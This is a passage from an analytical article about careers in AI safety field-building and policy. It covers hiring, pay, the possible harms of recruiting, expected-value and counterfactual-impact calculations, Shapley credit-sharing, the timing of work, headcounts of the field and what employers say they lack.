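People with long careers elsewhere object that this requirement favours insiders. Context is easiest to acquire at the field's conferences, in its shared offices and from friends who already work in it. The organisers of a 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, wrote that hiring depends mostly on referrals and "ecosystem fluency". LawAI pays eligible people $5,000 for referring a candidate it hires. A hospital administrator with no friends in AI safety may be an excellent COO but has little chance of hearing about the job informally.

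One reader of Topaz and colleagues' article, who had done this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects, argued that a really good programme manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, but that management skills are much harder to teach. A co-author replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions almost every week, that newcomers tend to make the wrong ones, and that attempts to learn enough can take months and often fail. Training one person also takes a large share of everyone's time in an organisation with only a few staff, such as Kairos, which had three people in January 2026.

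The reply is convincing for a programme manager on a team of three, but much less so for someone at a larger organisation that can divide the work. MATS told applicants for its recruiting job that a background in AI safety was "definitely not required", because other staff would judge whether candidates had the right technical skills and shared its mission. LawAI did not list knowledge of AI among the things it wanted in a COO, although its interviews may well have tested it. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, hired a people and operations manager from outside the field who had worked in consulting, online retail and the Singaporean civil service. Some employers now run reading groups for new staff, according to 80,000 Hours.

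Training someone also has to be compared with the alternative, which may be leaving the job vacant for months. The reply also omits a drawback of hiring for context, which is that an organisation that hires only people who already share its timelines is less likely to employ someone who questions them. Better data might settle how much context each job needs, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published work on hiring in the field, found many gaps and often outdated or unreliable sources.

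### Drawbacks for the people who do the work

Field-building is harder to explain to a future employer than research or a job in Congress. 80,000 Hours says that it offers weaker career capital outside AI safety, and that people move from direct work into field-building more easily than the other way round. Field-builders tend to learn a little about many subjects, produce less that they can show an employer, and get less training from experienced colleagues. But they meet a lot of people and can rise fast if their project grows. A programme manager who later wants to work in, say, health care can show experience with budgets and staff, while someone who has spent three years advising students on AI careers may find it harder to leave the field.

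These jobs have no standard entry route. A future researcher can take classes and apply for research fellowships, while a field-builder usually has to start something small, such as a meetup, or apply directly for jobs. Researchers get credit for their papers, but few readers hear of the managers who kept the projects going. Much of the work consists of mundane decisions, and even senior staff in small organisations sometimes do their own administration.

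80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job. Even so, employers advertised some high salaries in 2026:

| Job | Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Center for AI Safety | $220,000–$345,000 |
| Grantmaker, AI model safety | OpenAI Foundation | $220,000–$300,000 |
| Director of operations or COO | LawAI | $150,000–$280,000 |
| Research manager, Berkeley | MATS | $130,000–$180,000 |
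| Recruiting lead, Berkeley | MATS | $120,000–$170,000 |
| Generalist, outside the main hubs | Kairos | $105,000–$145,000 |
| Programme manager, London | MATS | £75,000–£130,000 |
| Events associate | Safe AI Forum | $68,750–$96,082 |

These are mostly experienced posts at well-funded organisations, several in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area, so their salaries are a poor guide to what a new graduate would earn. But people who choose field-building over policy probably need not expect lower pay. MATS pays its research managers about as much as GovAI pays its research fellows, and much more than a typical legislative assistant earns in the House of Representatives.

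### How field-building can do harm

The case for field-building is that one person can help many others into useful work, but one person's mistakes can also affect many others. An adviser might persuade a good civil servant to leave a ministry for a fellowship that doesn't lead to useful work. Kairos reports that more people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and gives this as one reason its participants are having an impact sooner. If AI develops more slowly than these people expect, or they can't find a job, they will bear most of the consequences.

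A clumsy introduction can also put able people off. 80,000 Hours thinks the most capable may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. Rejection may also discourage able people. Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a round in which it expected to accept "well over 500" people.

Other harms affect more than the people involved. Someone who takes the advice may do the job badly or alienate potential allies. Some critics think the field has made things worse, either by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so encouraging companies to build it faster, or by linking safety with liberal politics and so making agreement between political parties harder. Training programmes might also speed up AI development, since MATS lists safety jobs at frontier AI companies among its fellows' usual next steps. People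 disagree about whether such jobs make those companies safer or just more successful.

80,000 Hours has seen people give bad advice and put others off, but believes these outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It argues that field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers and doesn't force them down a particular path. Pathfinder's results give this some support, since it aims to produce group organisers but most of its participants have so far gone into research. Yet the charity also credits field-builders with changing what large numbers of people do, and a course with that much influence must also be partly responsible for careers that turn out badly.

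The charity also says people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. That is plausible for personal fit but much less so for impact. Someone who hates networking will find out within weeks of moving to Washington, but 80,000 Hours itself says that AI safety organisations often work on problems with few feedback loops, so a person could spend five years on useless research without realising it. Newcomers are especially unlikely to spot the mistake, because they sought advice from someone who knew more than they did.

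The charity's remaining argument is that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. It admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Its staff mostly meet those who stayed, so they would probably have this impression even if many others had walked away. Counting how many people are put off is also the wrong measure if, as the charity believes, the best people achieve far more than their peers. A student group gains nothing if it recruits ten ordinary researchers but puts off one person who would have done as much as all ten. A fairer test would follow everyone who came to a first meeting, including those who never came back.

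Even if all three arguments were right, they would only show that individuals seldom get bad advice or lose interest. Competent, well-advised people could still be speeding up AI or dividing the public. 80,000 Hours accepts that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building, but suggests they could instead recruit for the work they consider beneficial. For example, someone who wants slower AI development could train campaigners and refuse to send anyone to an AI company.

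## How the expected impact of a career is estimated

Careers advisers, especially in effective altruism, use expected value to estimate whether someone would prevent more harm by, for example, training campaigners or advising a senator. For each job, they list what might happen if the person takes it, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. Advisers normally start with the whole problem, narrow the estimate to one person's contribution, and then subtract what would have happened without that person.

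### From the problem to one more worker

Advisers look at three features of a problem: its size (how much harm it could do), its tractability (how much of that harm extra work would prevent) and its neglectedness (how few people work on it already). A simple way to combine them is:

expected lives saved by one more worker = lives at stake × fall in risk if the field doubled ÷ number of people already in the field

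Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, and that doubling the number of people who work on the problem would cut the chance to 9%. The size of the field is the only input anyone has tried to count. Dewi Erwan, chief executive of BlueDot Impact, said in October 2026 that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well. If the number is 2,500, each additional career would lower the risk by 4 in a million. Eight billion people are alive, so that comes to 32,000 expected lives saved.

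That number is so large mainly because of the invented fall of one percentage point. If doubling the field achieved a hundredth as much, the answer would be 320 lives. Neglectedness also matters a good deal. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, and the same calculation with 400 people gives six times as much impact per person. If the field grew to 100,000 people by 2030, as BlueDot Impact wants, one more worker would matter a fortieth as much as today. The formula probably exaggerates the advantage of joining early, because a tiny field may have no organisation ready to employ a newcomer.

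Some people also count everyone who might live in later centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of the danger tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same, *r*, in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, including this one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected 0.01/*r* centuries. That is a whole century if the risk is 1% per century, but only five years if it is 20%, because something else would probably kill everyone fairly soon anyway. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary and will fall steeply once humanity gets through it, but would need to defend that claim separately. The 32,000 figure isn't affected, since it counts only people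 alive now.

The next step is to adjust for personal fit. If an adviser expects somebody to achieve three times as much as the average person in the field, the estimate triples. The adjustment could be much larger if performance is heavy-tailed, with a few people producing a large share of the total. 80,000 Hours says this is often true of talent. Suppose nine researchers produce 1 unit each and the tenth produces 21. The average is 3, but most produce far less, so a newcomer who expects average results will probably be disappointed.

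80,000 Hours offers no measurements of performance in AI safety jobs. People of similar ability can get very unequal results. Ten congressional aides might draft equally good bills, but only one bill passes, because a hostile committee chairman retires. That aide has achieved more than the other nine together, but nobody could have predicted which aide would succeed. Only the part of the difference that people can predict should affect a career decision.

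### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

If Ruth turns down a job, the employer will usually hire someone else, and Ruth will do something else. An estimate of her counterfactual impact has to include both. Call the next-best candidate Omar:

Ruth's impact = Ruth's output in the job − Omar's output in the job + Omar's output elsewhere − Ruth's output elsewhere

As an invented example, suppose Ruth would produce 100 units in the job and 40 elsewhere, while Omar would produce 80 in the job and 30 elsewhere. Together they produce 130 units if Ruth takes the job, and 120 if she declines and Omar takes it. Her impact from taking the job is therefore 10 units, even though she produces 100 in it. The table shows the effect of changing one fact about Omar or the employer at a time.

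| Situation | Ruth takes the job | Ruth declines it | Ruth's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar is nearly as good and has other useful work | 100 + 30 = 130 | 80 + 40 = 120 | +10 |
| Omar would produce only 40 in the job | 100 + 30 = 130 | 40 + 40 = 80 | +50 |
| The employer would hire nobody | 100 + 30 = 130 | 30 + 40 = 70 | +60 |
| Omar would leave the field if rejected | 100 + 0 = 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 | −20 |

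In the last case, Ruth is the best candidate and does excellent work, but she should have stayed in her old job because the field lost 40 units there and gained only 20 in her new one.

80,000 Hours thinks employers often face a large gap between candidates. Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but the charity says only a small fraction typically have what employers want. The second-best candidate may be much weaker than the best, and employers sometimes struggle to fill a post at all, especially a senior one. Strong applicants are therefore hard to replace, but the charity adds that they tend to get several offers. Taking one job then means giving up other good ones, which raises the last term in the formula.

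The comparison should extend beyond Omar, because he may take a job that would otherwise have gone to a third person, who then displaces a fourth, and somebody may fill the job Ruth left. Nobody can trace the whole chain, but its final effect depends on what limits the field's size. If employers have money but can't find suitable people, Ruth's arrival eventually fills a post that would have stayed empty. If they have plenty of suitable people but too little money, her arrival pushes somebody out of the field, which gains only the difference between what she and that person would contribute.

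### A policy job with a chance of harm

An estimate for policy work usually needs a series of probabilities. For example, an aide might plan to work in Congress for five years and hope to improve one important law. The numbers here are again invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The aide gets a post that covers AI | 50% |
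| A serious AI bill moves forward during those years | 20% |
| The aide changes an important provision | 10% |
| The provision becomes law and an agency enforces it | 50% |
| All four | 0.5% |

80,000 Hours argues that people in fairly junior jobs can make a big difference because decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff. This would help explain the third figure, which may look high for a junior employee.

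Let one unit equal the good done by an ordinary policy researcher in a year. Suppose the provision, once enforced, has a 60% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 1,500 units of harm. The harm is larger because a bad law is difficult to repeal. On average, the enforced provision is worth 600 − 300 = 300 units. Multiplied by 0.5%, that gives 1.5 units for five years' work, less than the 5 units the aide would have achieved as an ordinary researcher.

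If the chance of harm rises from 20% to 32% and the chance of good falls by the same amount, the expected value drops to zero. At a 40% chance of harm, it is minus one unit. The four steps in the table don't affect whether the expected value is positive or negative, which depends entirely on what the law would do once in force. An aide could research the odds of every committee vote and still get the sign wrong. The law's effects are also the hardest part to learn about, as the American opioid laws showed.

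80,000 Hours advises people in government to build up expertise and contacts, to choose projects that match their abilities and, ideally, to rule out any course of action that might have a big negative impact. The last piece of advice is stricter than the arithmetic, under which the aide could go ahead despite a 20% chance of serious harm. The extra caution makes sense, because people who have worked on a proposal for years are likely to underestimate the harm it could do. They also work mostly with colleagues who have other priorities, so a provision's purpose can change before it passes.

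Long chains of probabilities also magnify errors. If each of the four probabilities could be half or double the figure in the table, the chance of success could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 8%, a 256-fold range. The table may also understate the aide's impact because it covers only one way of having it. The aide might also stop a bad bill, help a colleague or gain experience that leads to a better job. A fair estimate would include those possibilities, but it would require more guesses.

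### The multiplier

The case for field-building rests on an estimate that 80,000 Hours made for BlueDot Impact. By early 2026, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each person in this second group about 10% more likely to join the field. It therefore credits BlueDot with nearly 100 additional careers, or about 14 for each member of its seven-person team. 80,000 Hours concludes that each team member probably contributed more than they would have in a job without this multiplier effect.

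The result depends on the 10%, which is an assumption. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes and found none that had used a comparison group to measure such an effect. The table shows other possible values. Its last column uses the larger staff of 20 listed on BlueDot Impact's *About us* page later in 2026. By then, more than 10,000 people had taken a course.

| Share of the 1,000 who joined because of BlueDot | Careers added | Per person, team of 7 | Per person, team of 20 |
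|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| 30% | 300 | 43 | 15 |

The last column is too harsh, because a smaller team trained many of the 1,000. But the difference between the columns shows that dividing by current staff is a poor method, since BlueDot plans to grow to 50 people within a year and hiring them won't reduce its past impact. It would be better to compare the years of work put into the courses with the years of work they add. Suppose staff and course facilitators have put in 60 years in total, and each added career lasts five years. At 10%, BlueDot has turned 60 years of work into 500, and it would break even at 1.2%. So on these invented figures, the courses could have far less influence than 80,000 Hours assumes and still be worthwhile.

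80,000 Hours acknowledges that its calculation leaves out future alumni and current alumni who will find jobs later, both of which would raise the total. It also leaves out alumni who will leave the field and the work of people outside the staff, such as facilitators, which would lower it.

The calculation has two more serious omissions. The first is replaceability: if a graduate of the course takes a job that someone nearly as good would have filled, the field gains much less than a full career's work. The calculation also leaves out the value of the graduate's old job, which may have been useful too. For example, it counts no loss to public health when a doctor leaves that field to manage an AI fellowship.

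The people a course persuades may also differ from its other graduates. Someone who had already decided to work on AI safety would probably have found a way in without the course, while those who needed persuading may have been less committed or less suited to the work. If the 100 extra people achieve half as much as the average graduate, they add as much as 50 average graduates would. But a course can also get people who would have joined anyway into the field a year sooner, and the 10% figure excludes that benefit.

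The size of the field is another reason for caution. If it has two to three thousand full-time workers, between a third and a half of them may have taken a BlueDot course. The exact share is uncertain because the count of workers and the count of course graduates may define AI safety work differently. BlueDot may be extraordinarily influential, or most newcomers may now take the course, in which case many of them were already on their way into the field.

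### Who gets the credit

The same graduate may have read 80,000 Hours, taken a BlueDot course and completed a fellowship at MATS. If all three were necessary for the graduate's career, each organization can truthfully claim full credit for it, and adding up their claims counts one career three times.

Suppose a bill worth 100 units needs a lawyer to draft it and an organiser to win support. Without either of them it fails, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and together they are credited with twice the bill's value. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) proposes dividing the credit by a rule from game theory. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 100, so the lawyer and the organiser each have a Shapley value of 50.

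Shapley values always add up to the total impact, and people who contribute equally get equal credit regardless of who came first. The rule also works when counterfactual credit adds up to less than the total. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other. Neither therefore gets any counterfactual credit, but the Shapley rule gives them half each.

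Sempere applies the Shapley rule to hiring. In the example, an organisation has one job worth 100 units and three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, since another would step in, while the organisation's counterfactual impact is 100. The Shapley rule gives the organisation 75 and each applicant 8.33. With only one applicant, each side gets 50. Sempere infers that much of a post's impact belongs to whoever created it, which would favour founders and funders over the people they hire.

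The choice of rule can also change what people do. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work together on one project worth 100 units, which needs all twenty, or each do a separate project worth 10. Someone who maximises counterfactual impact joins the shared project, because the 100 units would be lost without them. If all twenty reason this way, they produce 100 units. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley value choose the separate projects and produce 200 units in total.

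Sempere concludes from cases like this, with an informal proof, that people who each maximise their Shapley value for a given cost will also maximise the total, but this can't be right in general. Suppose there are two equally good candidates, a job worth 100 that either could do alone, and a job worth 40 that nobody else wants. If both candidates go for the first job, the total is 100 and each has a Shapley value of 50. Neither would switch, because the second job would give them only 40. But if one of them had considered how much switching would add to the total, they would have taken the second job, and the total would have been 140.

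Counterfactual impact is the difference a decision makes, so it is the right measure for a person deciding what to do while others' plans stay fixed. The Shapley value is useful for sharing out credit afterwards. For example, a funder that pays for three training programmes should want to know if they are all reporting the same graduate. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work, but that is too strong as a guide to choosing a job.

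Neither rule helps much when people can succeed only by acting together. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this kind of difficulty "the problem of marginalism". They object that effective altruism's methods assume that benefits grow smoothly as people contribute more, which is often false. In politics, benefits often appear only once contributions pass a threshold. If a campaign needs 60 organisers to win and has 10, an eleventh adds nothing. Every potential organiser can correctly conclude that joining is pointless, even though the campaign would win if 50 of them joined.

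Defenders of expected value reply that people seldom know where the threshold is. If the campaign might need any number of organisers from 1 to 100, with equal probability, then each new organiser has a 1% chance of making it succeed. The usual method therefore credits each organiser with 1% of the value of victory, which is an equal share and a sensible answer. But the reply fails when everybody knows that the campaign is far from winning. Someone then has to estimate the value of recruiting all 50 and persuade them to commit together. Estimates made one career at a time will undervalue this part of an organiser's job.

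### What a researcher produces

The formula for replaceability treats output as a single number, but it is not obvious what counts as a policy researcher's output. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) contrasts two views. On the "product model", research is valuable because it produces written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research fits this model, since people want the vaccine. On the "field-building model", most of the value comes from researchers learning about the subject, meeting people in other disciplines, gaining enough authority for officials to listen to them, and training their juniors. Dafoe guesses that these benefits make up perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research. For technical AI safety, he gives the written product more weight, but still less than half.

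Dafoe argues that nobody can write a useful plan for governing advanced AI many years ahead. He compares the problem with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see that they would need global control. But the attempt to achieve that control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details Wells could not have known, including espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on having technically brilliant people ready at the time. Dafoe wants AI governance to have such people ready too, with access to whoever makes the decisions.

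Dafoe's view changes the estimate for a research job. Suppose another institute publishes the same findings a month before Ruth does. On the product model she has wasted most of her time, but on Dafoe's view she has still gained knowledge and contacts. Omar would have gained them too if he had got the job, so they don't make Ruth any harder to replace. They matter most if she will use them better than he would, or if her institute would otherwise have trained nobody.

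The 80% figure is one person's estimate, and Dafoe was trying to establish the field at the time. His view also makes failure hard to recognise, because anyone can defend a paper that nobody read as good training. As a partial safeguard, he suggests that researchers may still do best to aim for good papers and let the other benefits follow. He adds that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. Much of AI governance has moved in that direction since 2020. For example, a state that has to define a reportable incident by next spring needs a written definition, and will benefit little from research that only improved the researcher's judgement.

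### When the work takes place

An hour of work can also be worth more in one year than in another. The philosopher Toby Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The main argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach or duplicate something others would have done anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

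Other kinds of work are better done early. A change of direction helps more if it comes before much effort has gone into the wrong work. Education is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. Early work to grow a movement is especially valuable because new members recruit others, and Ord thought one early hour might produce a hundred later ones. Some research also has to be done in stages, each depending on the last, though he was less sure how much this mattered. He recommended focusing more on direction, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and on research into specific risks after that.

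That decade ended in 2024, and the time left for growth is now shorter. Ord was working with surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, about 25 to 35 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. If a movement grows by 15% a year, an hour of recruiting grows to a hundred hours in 33 years, but to only about five in the 12 years before 2038. At 30% a year, it grows to 23 hours in those 12 years. A fivefold return is still good, but misjudging the quality of the recruits could easily cancel it out.

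Ord thinks slow projects can still be worth doing. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to starting an organisation or rising through a government department. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

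Delay has another drawback besides the lost 20%. Ord points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he added that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete. He favours a mixture of quick and slow projects across the whole field. Someone unusually well suited to a slow path, such as a civil service career, has less reason to abandon it than the most alarming forecasts suggest, though a mixture across the field doesn't settle which path an individual should choose.

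### Guesses and the wrong sign

A fair objection to these estimates is that almost every number in them is a guess. Multiplying guesses can give a precise but unreliable answer, and someone who wants to recommend a job can nearly always find inputs that favour it. BlueDot's multiplier falls from 14 to 1.4 if the assumed effect is 1% instead of 10%, and no published measurement rules out either figure.

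People who use the method reply that every career choice rests on guesses, and that writing them down at least lets others challenge them. Their better argument is that a comparison needs fewer guesses than a total. When Ruth compares two AI safety jobs, she can often leave out the chance of catastrophe and the effect of doubling the field, because they affect both jobs equally. She still has to judge how good she would be at each job, who would do it if she didn't and how soon it would produce results, but employers and former colleagues can help her with that. On this view, the estimate of 32,000 lives is nearly useless, but the table about Ruth and Omar is useful even if its numbers are rough.

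Comparing jobs doesn't show whether their impact is positive or negative, however. If AI safety work does more harm than good overall, the job with the bigger multiplier is the worse one. Suppose that, of the 100 careers that 80,000 Hours credits to BlueDot, 80 people do one unit of good each while 20 join AI companies and speed up dangerous development. The total would be negative if each of the 20 did more than four units of harm. With heavy-tailed results, one graduate who founded a very successful AI company could outweigh all the others.

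The common reply that unforeseeable good and bad effects should roughly cancel out may be reasonable for truly random effects, such as those of whom a graduate happens to sit next to at a conference. It is a poor answer when people have specific reasons to expect harm and equally specific reasons to expect good, and can't tell which are stronger. This is the case in the dispute over safety jobs at AI companies, where assuming that the two effects are equal doesn't help someone who is unsure which side is right.

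The uncertainty gives people some reason to prefer jobs they can leave and projects they can stop, as long as they would notice if things went wrong. For example, if the organizers of a course record where its graduates go, they will find out within a few years whether many are joining companies the organizers distrust, and they can change whom they admit.

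## Headcounts, job advertisements and what employers say they lack

Estimates of one person's impact in AI safety depend heavily on how many people work in the field and on how good the next-best candidate would be. Several people have estimated the field's size. Nobody has directly measured how good next-best candidates are, but job advertisements and interviews with employers give some idea of who is hard to find.

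### How many people work in AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed count, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with about 600 at technical organisations and 500 at non-technical ones. Two half-time employees count as one FTE.

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find the organisations. He guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety from its website, LinkedIn page and publications. For non-technical institutes with broader interests, he tried to count only the staff who focused on AI safety.

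McAleese first counted 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs, then revised the count after readers pointed out errors and omissions. The current version gives 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, although the list printed with it still has the old 45 entries. The difference of 11 FTEs is small compared with the guesswork in individual entries. For example, McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 people, but one of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing advanced AI. The list gives 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group, but one of its members estimated 18.

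Missing organisations are a bigger problem. The printed list has no entry for RAND, IAPS, the Institute for Law & AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, BlueDot Impact, Kairos, the Horizon Institute or 80,000 Hours. The later revision added only 11 people, so it can't have filled the gap. Readers also noticed that the list left out Chinese institutes and university researchers who work on safety without calling it that.

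McAleese classified whole organisations rather than individual jobs, so the finance director of a technical laboratory would count as a technical FTE. MATS and Constellation, which had 38 people between them, also count as technical, even though both need staff to run their programmes. The number of non-technical jobs in AI safety was therefore probably well above 500, even allowing for some overcounting at the broader institutes.

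Non-technical work has clearly grown, but nobody knows how fast. McAleese put growth at about 30% a year for non-technical staff and 21% for technical staff. These rates are unreliable because he assumed that every organisation had always had as many staff as in 2025. He counts an institute founded in 2016 that now has 25 people as having had 25 in 2016, so all the measured growth comes from new organisations. His estimates of 100 non-technical staff in 2022 and 500 in 2025 give a rate of 71% a year, but his second search covered more organisations. On the printed 2025 list, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people, which on the same assumption implies growth of less than 20% a year since then.

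Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* listed a reliable headcount among the things the field still needed. At McAleese's growth rates, his 1,100 would have grown to only about 1,400 by October 2026. Dewi Erwan's figure of two to three thousand is well above that, so Erwan was probably using a broader definition of who counts.

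Safety teams at the AI companies appear to be small. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta add up to 110 people, well below the capacity of such a flight. But on the technical side he counted only teams that work full time on safety research, which leaves out most of the people who protect the companies' models from theft.

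Grantmaking employs even fewer people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The number is growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, for example, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

### What employers advertise

80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 advertisements from 540 organisations for jobs in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each advertisement with the main skills required, sometimes two or three. A field-builder obtained the data from 80,000 Hours and worked out how often each skill appeared, overall and in 349 advertisements for leadership jobs, which had words such as "Director", "Head" or "Chief" in their titles.

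| Skill | All advertisements | Leadership jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |
| Strategy | 12% | 27% |

Strategy jobs were labelled as operations until June 2024, so the figures for operations are somewhat too high and the overall figure for strategy covers only advertisements placed since then.

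Employers ask for research skills most often, but these don't always mean machine learning. In 414 of the 890 policy advertisements, employers also asked for research skills, and many of those jobs presumably involve writing reports about laws and institutions. People who want to work in policy would therefore benefit from learning research methods. Few advertisements mentioned law (44) or finance (43). Employers also wanted policy skills for most of the legal jobs and operations skills for most of the finance jobs, so few advertised jobs suit people with only legal or financial skills.

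AI companies placed 645 of the advertisements. They asked for information security skills in about half of them and software engineering in 39%, but for policy skills in only 14%, strategy in 8% and operations in 7%. They still advertised 90 policy jobs in three years.

Public bodies placed 386 advertisements, and 55% of them asked for policy skills. This figure is misleadingly low for most of government, because the UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the advertisements and hires many researchers and engineers. Among the other public bodies, 75% of advertisements asked for policy skills and only 12% for software engineering.

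Nonprofits asked for research skills in 47% of their 440 advertisements, policy skills in 30% and outreach skills in 21%. The outreach figure is three times the share on the board as a whole, so a campaigner or communications specialist probably has a better chance at a nonprofit than at a company or government agency.

The labels show only the most important skills. Nearly half the advertisements for directors, heads and chiefs had no management label, though most of those people surely have to manage somebody. Some of the jobs without a research label may also need a person who understands research. The leadership figures therefore suggest, but do not prove, that a strong manager with no research background can reach the top of an AI safety organisation.

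Job advertisements can't establish the analyst's conclusion that the field should probably not try to turn researchers into leaders. An organisation that promotes one of its own researchers has no reason to advertise, and neither does a researcher who founds a new organisation. The data show which skills employers want when they look outside for a leader, which is useful to an outsider but is little evidence of who makes the best leader.

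The board also omits jobs that employers fill privately, which are probably more common at senior levels. One advertisement may lead to several hires, and an employer may advertise the same job twice. 80,000 Hours decides which jobs are promising enough to list, so the high share for information security partly reflects the charity's view that security matters.

The main limitation of job advertisements is that they show what employers want but not what they struggle to find. A job filled within a week counts the same as one that stays vacant for a year.

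### What employers say they lack

Several groups have asked employers directly, though the samples are small. In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations that work on making AI go well. Its *Survey results* lists four kinds of people the leaders found especially hard to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. None of the four has to be an engineer. The summary doesn't say how many leaders mentioned each kind.

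Employers seem to disagree about how much experience people need. The leaders told 80,000 Hours that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for a policy job. Several also said that, outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach a talented person, or someone with a few years of relevant experience, enough about AI safety. They strongly advised applicants to publish their work to show employers what they can do.

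BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is less encouraging. The more than ten hiring managers BlueDot spoke to, in research, policy and communications, mainly wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. For example, they wanted a policy lead to have worked directly with government, built a strong network and turned complicated research into clear memos. A few impressive projects could substitute for long experience.

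The two accounts may describe different jobs, since most of BlueDot's examples are senior. Both organisations also had something to promote. 80,000 Hours ended its summary by pointing readers to more than 300 vacancies on its job board, and BlueDot recommended its own course as the way to gain the missing knowledge.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. The main problem they described was a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. An organisation might have money for five more researchers but nobody with time to guide them, so it would hire only people who could work almost alone. Some larger organisations could have managed more people, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented them from hiring.

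Employers who recruited for governance jobs told MATS that many technically strong candidates didn't understand government. Some didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. The employers thought people learn much of this only on the job, and that a placement in a congressional office or agency teaches far more than a policy project done alone. They also valued people who could work with opponents and accept a partial victory. These findings are weaker than MATS's findings on technical hiring because it interviewed fewer governance employers.

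In a separate study, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety looked at jobs in operations, management and organisation-building. They approached about 20 organisations and based their first findings on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance groups. Several participants said the field had plenty of keen junior people but lacked senior ones who understood how businesses and governments work. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the jobs they filled each year were related to operations in AI safety.

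One leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding operations staff was no longer a major problem, because a referral had recently led to the right person. Employers in the study also used different standards, so an applicant who impressed one could seem unsuitable to another. Some cared most about commitment to the mission and thought new staff could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first because they thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects was probably committed already.

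Kairos and Constellation made the strongest claim about scarcity in April 2026, when they announced a training programme for generalists, meaning people who manage, organise or run operations. After speaking to about 30 senior leaders, they said that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements. These were strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The organisers published no data on individual vacancies, and they had a reason to emphasise scarcity because they were recruiting for the programme.

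### Automation and junior jobs

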